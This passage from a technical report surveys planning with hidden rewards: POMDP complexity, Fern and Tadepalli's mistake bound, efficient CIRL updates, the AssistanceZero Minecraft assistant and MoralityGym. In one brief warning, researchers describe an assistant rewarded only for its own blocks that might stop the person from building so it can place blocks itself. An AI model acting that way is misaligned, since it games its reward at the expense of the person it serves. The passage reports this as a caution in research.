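Every POMDP in this report so far has been small enough to solve by hand. The hallway robot had two candidate rewards, so its belief was a single number, and it never had to plan more than a few steps ahead. A robot in a real house would need a probability for each of many candidate rewards and a plan that covers weeks of chores, questions and interruptions. Even if its designer gets the candidates and the observation model right, a computer still has to find a good policy.

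### Why hidden states make planning hard

In a POMDP, the best action depends on everything the agent has observed, so a plan has to branch after every observation. Suppose a robot has three actions and receives one of two answers after each. A three-step plan needs one action for the start, one for each possible first answer and one for each possible pair of answers, which makes seven choices and 3⁷ = 2,187 possible plans. A five-step plan needs 31 choices, so there are about 600 trillion possible plans. The number of ten-step plans has 489 digits.

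Good algorithms discard most plans without examining them, but they have limits. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that the partially observed problem is PSPACE-complete when the agent plans for a fixed number of steps. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size, however long it takes. A PSPACE-complete problem is at least as hard as any other in the class, including NP-complete problems such as planning the shortest tour of many cities, for which computer scientists generally expect that no fast algorithm exists. Fully observed MDPs are much easier and can be solved in polynomial time.

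Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also showed that, most likely, no amount of advance computation by the manufacturer would let an agent act optimally with only modest time and memory once it is deployed.

If the problem has no fixed end, it is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can determine for every POMDP whether some policy reaches a given expected reward. Discounting makes this less serious in practice. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, rewards after step 460 add less than 1 point to a maximum total of 100, so a designer can ignore them. But the remaining 460-step problem is still PSPACE-complete in general. Settling for a roughly optimal policy doesn't remove the difficulty either. According to *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, efficient algorithms are unlikely to guarantee a policy within a constant factor of the best one, and for some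 versions of the problem they provably can't.

These worst-case results rule out a fast method that works for every POMDP, but some POMDPs, such as the tiger problem, are still easy to solve.

### Hiding only the goal

An ethical POMDP can be as hard to solve as a general POMDP, even though θ never changes and the robot may be able to see everything else. The hidden-goal MDP has exactly this form, and Fern and Tadepalli (2010), in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*, proved that it is PSPACE-complete too, even when every action has a predictable effect. General POMDPs with predictable effects are only NP-complete. The hidden-goal problem stays harder because the person may act at random, so uncertainty remains even when the effects of actions are predictable.

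The proof turns a logic puzzle into an assistance problem. A person and an assistant take turns setting switches, and the person sets theirs at random. The person's hidden goal is one condition from a list, and the assistant scores 1 if that condition holds at the end. Suppose there are two switches and the possible goals are "at least one switch is on" and "at least one switch is off". The assistant can satisfy both by always setting the second switch opposite to the first. With hundreds of switches and conditions, deciding whether the assistant has a strategy that always satisfies every condition is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

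The person in this puzzle behaves the same way whatever their goal, so the assistant learns nothing about the goal until it is too late to use it. Fern and Tadepalli call such cases pathological compared with those likely to arise in practice. An owner who answers questions or picks up a broom gives the robot evidence much earlier. Fern and Tadepalli therefore looked for a restricted problem in which people behave more sensibly.

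### At most three mistakes for eight goals

In the restricted model, the assistant offers help before each of the person's actions. For example, the hallway robot might bring its owner a broom. If the owner finds sweeping acceptable, they take the broom and the pair gains 1 point. Otherwise the owner ignores the broom and carries on, and the score doesn't change. An assistant that knew the goal would gain a point at every step, so the robot's regret is the number of offers the owner rejects.

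Fern and Tadepalli analyse a robot that never plans ahead. It keeps a list of the goals that the owner's behaviour hasn't ruled out. At each step, for each action, it adds up the starting probabilities of the listed goals that would make that action acceptable. It then offers help with the action that has the highest total.

Every rejection removes at least half of the probability left on the list. For example, the owner might reject the robot's offer of a broom by fetching a mop instead.

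- If the goals that accept sweeping had at least half of the remaining probability, the rejection eliminates all of them, so at most half is left.
- If they had less than half, the goals that accept mopping had no more than that, or the robot would have offered a mop. Only goals that accept mopping can stay on the list, so less than half is left.

After n rejections, the list therefore has a total probability of at most 1/2ⁿ. The true goal g is always on the list, so its own starting probability I(g) can't be more than 1/2ⁿ, and the number of rejections can't be more than log₂(1/I(g)). Averaging over the goals gives the bound

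expected number of rejections ≤ Σ_g I(g) log₂(1/I(g))

The right-hand side is the entropy of the starting probabilities, a standard measure of uncertainty in bits. With eight equally likely goals, the entropy is log₂ 8 = 3, and in this case the robot makes at most three mistakes, whichever goal is true and however long the task lasts.

If one of the eight goals has a probability of 0.9 and the others share the rest equally, the entropy is only about 0.75. The robot makes fewer than one mistake on average, but it may make as many as six if the owner has one of the unlikely goals. A robot that treats all eight goals as equally likely never makes more than three. The designer can therefore choose between fewer mistakes on average and fewer mistakes for owners with unlikely goals.

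No assistant could do much better in general. Fern and Tadepalli describe a case with eight goals in which every policy makes at least 1.5 mistakes on average. Finding the best policy is still PSPACE-complete in this restricted model, so their result shows that an assistant can sometimes do well without solving its decision problem. If the person always has only one acceptable action, the short-sighted policy is optimal.

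The proof holds only if people never reject help that suits them and never act against their goal. If an owner absent-mindedly picked up the mop, the robot would permanently remove the owner's true goal from its list. A robot that allowed for such slips could never completely rule out a goal, so the halving argument would no longer apply.

### When wrong help is harmful

The bound limits how many mistakes the robot makes, which is useful only if each mistake does little harm. Cake or Death has two equally likely goals, so its entropy is 1 and the bound allows one mistake. The guarantee is useless if that mistake is killing three people, because nobody can ignore an unethical act the way an owner can ignore an unwanted broom.

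The short-sighted policy also ignores how bad a mistake would be. If an action is acceptable under goals with 51% of the probability, the robot may choose it even if it would be catastrophic under the remaining goals. The robot never asks a question, because in this model offering the wrong help serves as a question without penalty.

The model also excludes harm to anyone except the person receiving help, so under this model the robot has made no mistake if the owner happily accepts the vacuum cleaner and wakes the child.

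One way to limit the harm from wrong help is to let the assistant only give advice. De Peuter and Kaski (2023), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, designed an assistant that suggests actions while a person makes every decision. It starts out unsure of both the person's reward and the biases that might lead them to reject good advice, and it updates its beliefs about both from their responses. The planning algorithm repeatedly draws a possible reward and set of biases from these beliefs and simulates what would follow from each suggestion. It can therefore favour suggestions that help the assistant learn about the person, such as one that different kinds of people would react to differently.

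In tests, simulated people planning a day trip or managing a stock of goods did better with advice than with assistants that learned the reward first and then took over. An assistant that could both advise and act did better still, but it offered less of the protection that comes from leaving the person in control.

That protection depends on people recognising bad advice. In De Peuter and Kaski's model, a person picks an action, then switches to the suggested one with a probability that depends on the difference in value between the two. Suppose the hallway owner cares about the child's sleep and is about to sweep, which is worth 8. The assistant suggests vacuuming, which is worth −10. If the difference is multiplied by 0.2, as in the earlier hallway calculations, the owner follows the bad advice about 2.7% of the time. That rate might be acceptable for household chores, but not for decisions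 that could kill someone.

### Taking the person's choices out of the search

Assistance games are harder to solve because the person is also choosing a policy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turn the game into a POMDP by introducing an imaginary coordinator. Each hidden state of the POMDP combines a state of the world with a value of θ, so there are |S| × |Θ| of them. A house with 1,000 states and 50 candidate rewards would have 50,000 hidden states, which is manageable.

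The number of actions is the real problem, because the coordinator's rule for the person has to cover every possible θ. The number of combinations of a rule and a robot action is

|A^H|^|Θ| × |A^R|

where A^H and A^R are the actions open to the person and the robot. If the person has five actions and there are 50 candidate rewards, there are about 9 × 10³⁴ rules for the person alone.

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) gives a way to avoid searching through these rules. Planning algorithms for POMDPs usually work backwards from the last step, so when the algorithm considers the current step, it already has the robot's follow-up plan for each action the person might take. The person knows θ and sees the state, so the algorithm can calculate the person's best action under each θ and ignore every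 other rule.

Let σ be a plan in which the robot takes action a^R now and then follows plan v(a^H) after seeing the person take action a^H. Its value in hidden state s, which includes θ, is

α_σ(s) = R(s) + γ max_{a^H} Σ_{s′} T(s, a^H, a^R, s′) α_{v(a^H)}(s′)

The maximum over a^H replaces the search through all the rules. Malik and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is still optimal and that the change reduces the time and memory needed for each planning step by a factor of |A^H|^|Θ|. The original reduction assumed that people always choose perfectly. A designer can remove this assumption by replacing the maximum with an average over the actions of a Boltzmann-rational person.

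They tested the method on a cooking game in which a person and a robot prepare ingredients together and only the person knows the recipe. At each step, either of them can prepare one ingredient or nothing. With two ingredients, solving the game took this long:

| Possible recipes | Standard method | Malik and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
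| 4 | Ran out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 6 | Ran out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

With a third ingredient, the standard method had not finished after two hours, while the new one finished in five seconds. Combined with an approximate solver, the new method could handle a game with about ten billion states.

Solving larger games also let Malik and colleagues see how the players would behave. In one solution, a person who wants soup starts with tomatoes, and one who wants a sandwich does nothing for a turn. The pause wastes time, but the robot can infer from it that the meal isn't soup. The solved game always produced the right meal, whereas a robot that assumed the person was acting alone failed up to half the time. The people were simulated, however, and only a small pilot study suggested that real people would teach this way.

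The improvement removes the exponential growth in the number of the person's rules, but planning with hidden states remains hard. The algorithm also calculates a separate value for each candidate reward, which works for six recipes but not for a set of candidates too large to list.

### A guarantee of 63%

In a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues asked how well a person and an assistant could learn to cooperate without solving the game in advance. In each round, the person sees their current preference and acts, the assistant sees only that action and responds, and both receive the same reward between 0 and 1. Even with only ten possible preferences, and five actions each for the person and the assistant, there are about 30 billion pairs of policies.

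This problem can be reduced to a more familiar one. An assistant's policy is a list of responses, one for each action the person might take. Given that list, the person chooses the action whose response best suits their preference. Adding a response helps less when the list already contains a good one for the same preference. Mathematicians call such diminishing returns submodularity, and fast algorithms exist for many problems that have it.

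Over many rounds, the average reward of the resulting algorithms approaches at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the average shortfall from that level shrinks with the fourth root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. If the person and the agent agree beforehand on a code for announcing the person's new policies, halving it takes only four times as many.

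Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better fraction unless RP = NP. RP is a class of problems that computers can solve quickly using random choices. If RP equalled NP, computers could solve every NP-complete problem quickly this way, which few researchers expect. The problem is hard because one action may have to serve several preferences. The difficulty would disappear if the person could send a separate, free signal for each preference.

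An assistant with a hidden ethical reward couldn't use these algorithms without changes, because Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' assistant sees the reward after it acts. A hallway robot that saw a score of −10 after vacuuming would immediately know that sleep mattered most. The designer could replace the reward with the owner's rating, but a rating is only feedback, so the robot would again need an observation model to interpret it.

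The setting differs in two other ways. A hidden ethical reward implies long interactions under a single fixed preference, a case the researchers leave to later work. The setting also requires the person to run a learning algorithm that seldom changes its policy, so that the assistant has time to adapt, and few owners would do that.

Even a valid guarantee of 63% may be too weak for ethics. Suppose that the reward is 1 when nobody gets hurt and 0 when somebody does, and that the best pair of policies never hurts anyone. The guarantee would still allow harm in about 37% of rounds. The algorithms might do far better in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

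### Building a house without seeing the plan

*AssistanceZero* tests whether neural networks can find good policies, without guarantees, for a much larger assistance game. A person builds a house in the video game Minecraft from a blueprint that the assistant can't see. The assistant can watch, move around, and place or break blocks. Each correct change to the building adds 1 point and each incorrect change subtracts 1. The building area measures 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20.

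The researchers first tried PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts a policy by trial and error. It could build a house when it knew the goal, but it was almost useless as an assistant. Early in training, the clearest signal was that placing a block usually loses a point, so it learned to do little or nothing. The researchers also tried rewarding the assistant only for its own correct blocks. This helped slightly, but they warn that it could be dangerous, because the assistant might stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

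Their own algorithm separates predicting the goal from choosing actions. A neural network looks at everything that has happened and makes four predictions:

- which type of block belongs at each location
- what the person will do next
- how much reward will follow
- which actions look promising for the assistant

A tree search then simulates different sequences of actions and uses these predictions to compare them. AlphaZero used the same basic method to reach superhuman play at chess and Go, but it was given the rules and the scoring. Here θ is unknown, so the search uses the network's prediction of the blueprint as an approximate belief about it. The network assigns probabilities to the blocks at each location, so the computer doesn't have to list all 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses.

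With a simulated builder, the *AssistanceZero* assistant placed 27% of the house and cut the builder's block actions from 200 to 158. The best version of PPO placed 7% and cut the builder's actions to 191. Switching off the tree search after training made no difference, so the network had learned to act well without it.

The simulated builder matters because it is the assistant's observation model. The researchers recorded five people in 18 building sessions and compared eight models with what those people did.

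| Model of the builder | Prediction error when building alone | House finished after 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Approximately Boltzmann-rational, trained with PPO | 12.23 | 96% |
| Imitates the recorded people | 1.89 | 17% |
| Imitation combined with planning | 1.98 | 44% |
| Real people | – | 42% |

The Boltzmann-rational builder predicted people's actions badly and worked much too fast. Imitation predicted individual actions well, but its small errors accumulated until it fell behind. The combined model matched people in both individual actions and pace, and the researchers used it to train their final assistant. Much work on learning rewards relies on the Boltzmann formula, so its poor fit here is a concern, although this result from Minecraft building doesn't show that the formula fits answers to moral questions equally badly.

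They then compared the final assistant with two others whose training copied common methods for training language models. One predicted what a builder would do next and acted when it was confident, as an autocomplete program does. The other received further training to imitate an expert human assistant. All three worked with the combined model of the builder.

| Assistant | House completed | Builder's block actions | Share built by assistant |
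|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Autocomplete | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates an expert | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The human study showed a similar pattern. Each participant built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitating assistant, with the *AssistanceZero* assistant and with a human expert, in random order. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the imitating assistant's helpfulness at 1.7, the *AssistanceZero* assistant's at 3.1 and the expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer block actions with the *AssistanceZero* assistant than alone. The assistant learned from corrections. For example, after the person broke one or two wrong blocks in a row, it removed the rest of that row.

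This is the best evidence that an agent can act usefully under uncertainty about an enormous number of possible goals. But mistakes in building a house are minor and easy to fix. A wrong block loses a point or two and anyone can remove it, so wrong help does almost as little harm as in Fern and Tadepalli's model. The assistant also learned to predict blueprints by training on a large collection of them, with the correct answer available each time. To train an ethical agent this way, a designer would need a collection of correct ethical rewards, and could hardly assemble one without first working out what is right.

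### How language models learn from feedback

Developers usually train a language model to predict text, then to imitate good replies, and finally to score highly on a single reward function learned from human feedback. Fitting this function discards any uncertainty about what people meant, unless the developers take special steps to preserve that uncertainty.

*AssistanceZero* raises the further problem that people usually judge one reply at a time. Suppose a request has two equally likely meanings. A reply that guesses right gets a rating of 10, one that guesses wrong gets 2, and a question about which meaning the user intended gets 4, because it hasn't helped yet. Guessing averages 6, so the model learns not to ask. If people instead judged the whole conversation and deducted 1 point for the extra message, asking and then answering correctly would get 9.

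The Minecraft experiments don't include a full version of this training. The researchers explain that people would have to compare single actions, and more than half of an assistant's actions are movements. It would be hard to say whether a step to the left was more helpful than a step up. The experiments therefore show that the assistance game did better than imitation, but not that it would do better than training on human judgements.

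Some recent methods do more than estimate a single reward. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* learns a separate reward for each user, and *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* chooses which questions to ask, but both concern how to learn rewards from comparisons. An agent that solves a POMDP also has to decide during a task whether a question is worth the interruption.

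*AssistanceZero* outlines how developers could train a language model to do this. The messages in a conversation would be the actions, and θ would be a written task description that the assistant can't see. One language model would play the user, and another would read the description and judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would gain by asking about anything unclear, and fooling the simulated user wouldn't help, because the judge would use the real task description. For programming, θ could be a set of hidden tests, which would reward the assistant for finding bugs that the user hadn't noticed.

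The proposal suits tasks where a judge, given a description, can recognise success. For an ethical reward, the judge would need to know which ethical view was right, or the developers would have to choose one and write it down. The assistant would then learn to identify which of the developers' descriptions applied, and would do no better than those descriptions when they were wrong.

### What ethics researchers have tested

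Research on ethics in reinforcement learning has made little use of any of these methods. Vishwanath and colleagues started with 605 search results and sorted the relevant papers by type of reinforcement learning. (They give the number of relevant papers as 62 in one place and 48 in another.)

| Type of reinforcement learning | Papers listed |
|---|---|
| Standard methods | 14 |
| Several objectives at once | 13 |
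| Inverse reinforcement learning and variants | 7 |
| Other methods | 5 |
| Constrained or safe reinforcement learning | 3 |
| POMDPs | 2 |

The review lists one of the two POMDP papers under virtue ethics and the other under rule-based ethics, and neither under human experts' values. Its table probably understates interest in hidden rewards, though, because it lists a paper on an assistance game with a robot chef under inverse reinforcement learning, and the review doesn't cite Abel and colleagues. Ten years after their proposal, *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) still assesses that proposal by its two toy dilemmas.

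Researchers also rarely test their agents on the same problems. Vishwanath and colleagues found only one family of test problems in common use, in which several agents have to share resources fairly. Most teams invented their own settings, such as a version of Pac-Man in which eating ghosts is unethical, and usually compared their agent with one that had no ethical component. This comparison can show that an ethical component changes the agent's behavior, but not whether a hidden reward works better than a rule or a fixed penalty.

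*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) has since provided a shared set of 98 environments based on the trolley problem. Designers rank the norms that apply, and a policy's score is a weighted average of how well it follows each norm. The weights are so unequal that a small improvement on a higher norm outweighs everything below it. With two norms and the paper's example settings, the higher norm has a weight of 200 and the lower one has a weight of 1.

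In one environment, a trolley will kill five people. The agent can divert it onto three others, or push one person onto the track to save the five. The paper's formula gives these scores under the two possible rankings:

| Action | Avoiding personal harm ranks first | Minimising deaths ranks first |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Divert the trolley | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push the person | 0.004 | 0.796 |

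In Rosen and colleagues' tests, the designer fixed the ranking beforehand, so the agents didn't have to discover it. Existing safe reinforcement learning methods still showed serious limitations.

A designer could adapt the environment to test a hidden ethical reward by not telling the agent which ranking applies and letting it ask. If both rankings are equally likely, an agent that can't ask should divert the trolley, for an average score of 0.70. An agent that receives a reliable answer can divert the trolley under the first ranking and push the person under the second, for an average of about 0.90. An agent should therefore ask if asking lowers its score by less than about 0.20. That figure depends on treating a point under one ranking as equal to a point under the other, which the formula does by putting every score between 0 and 1.
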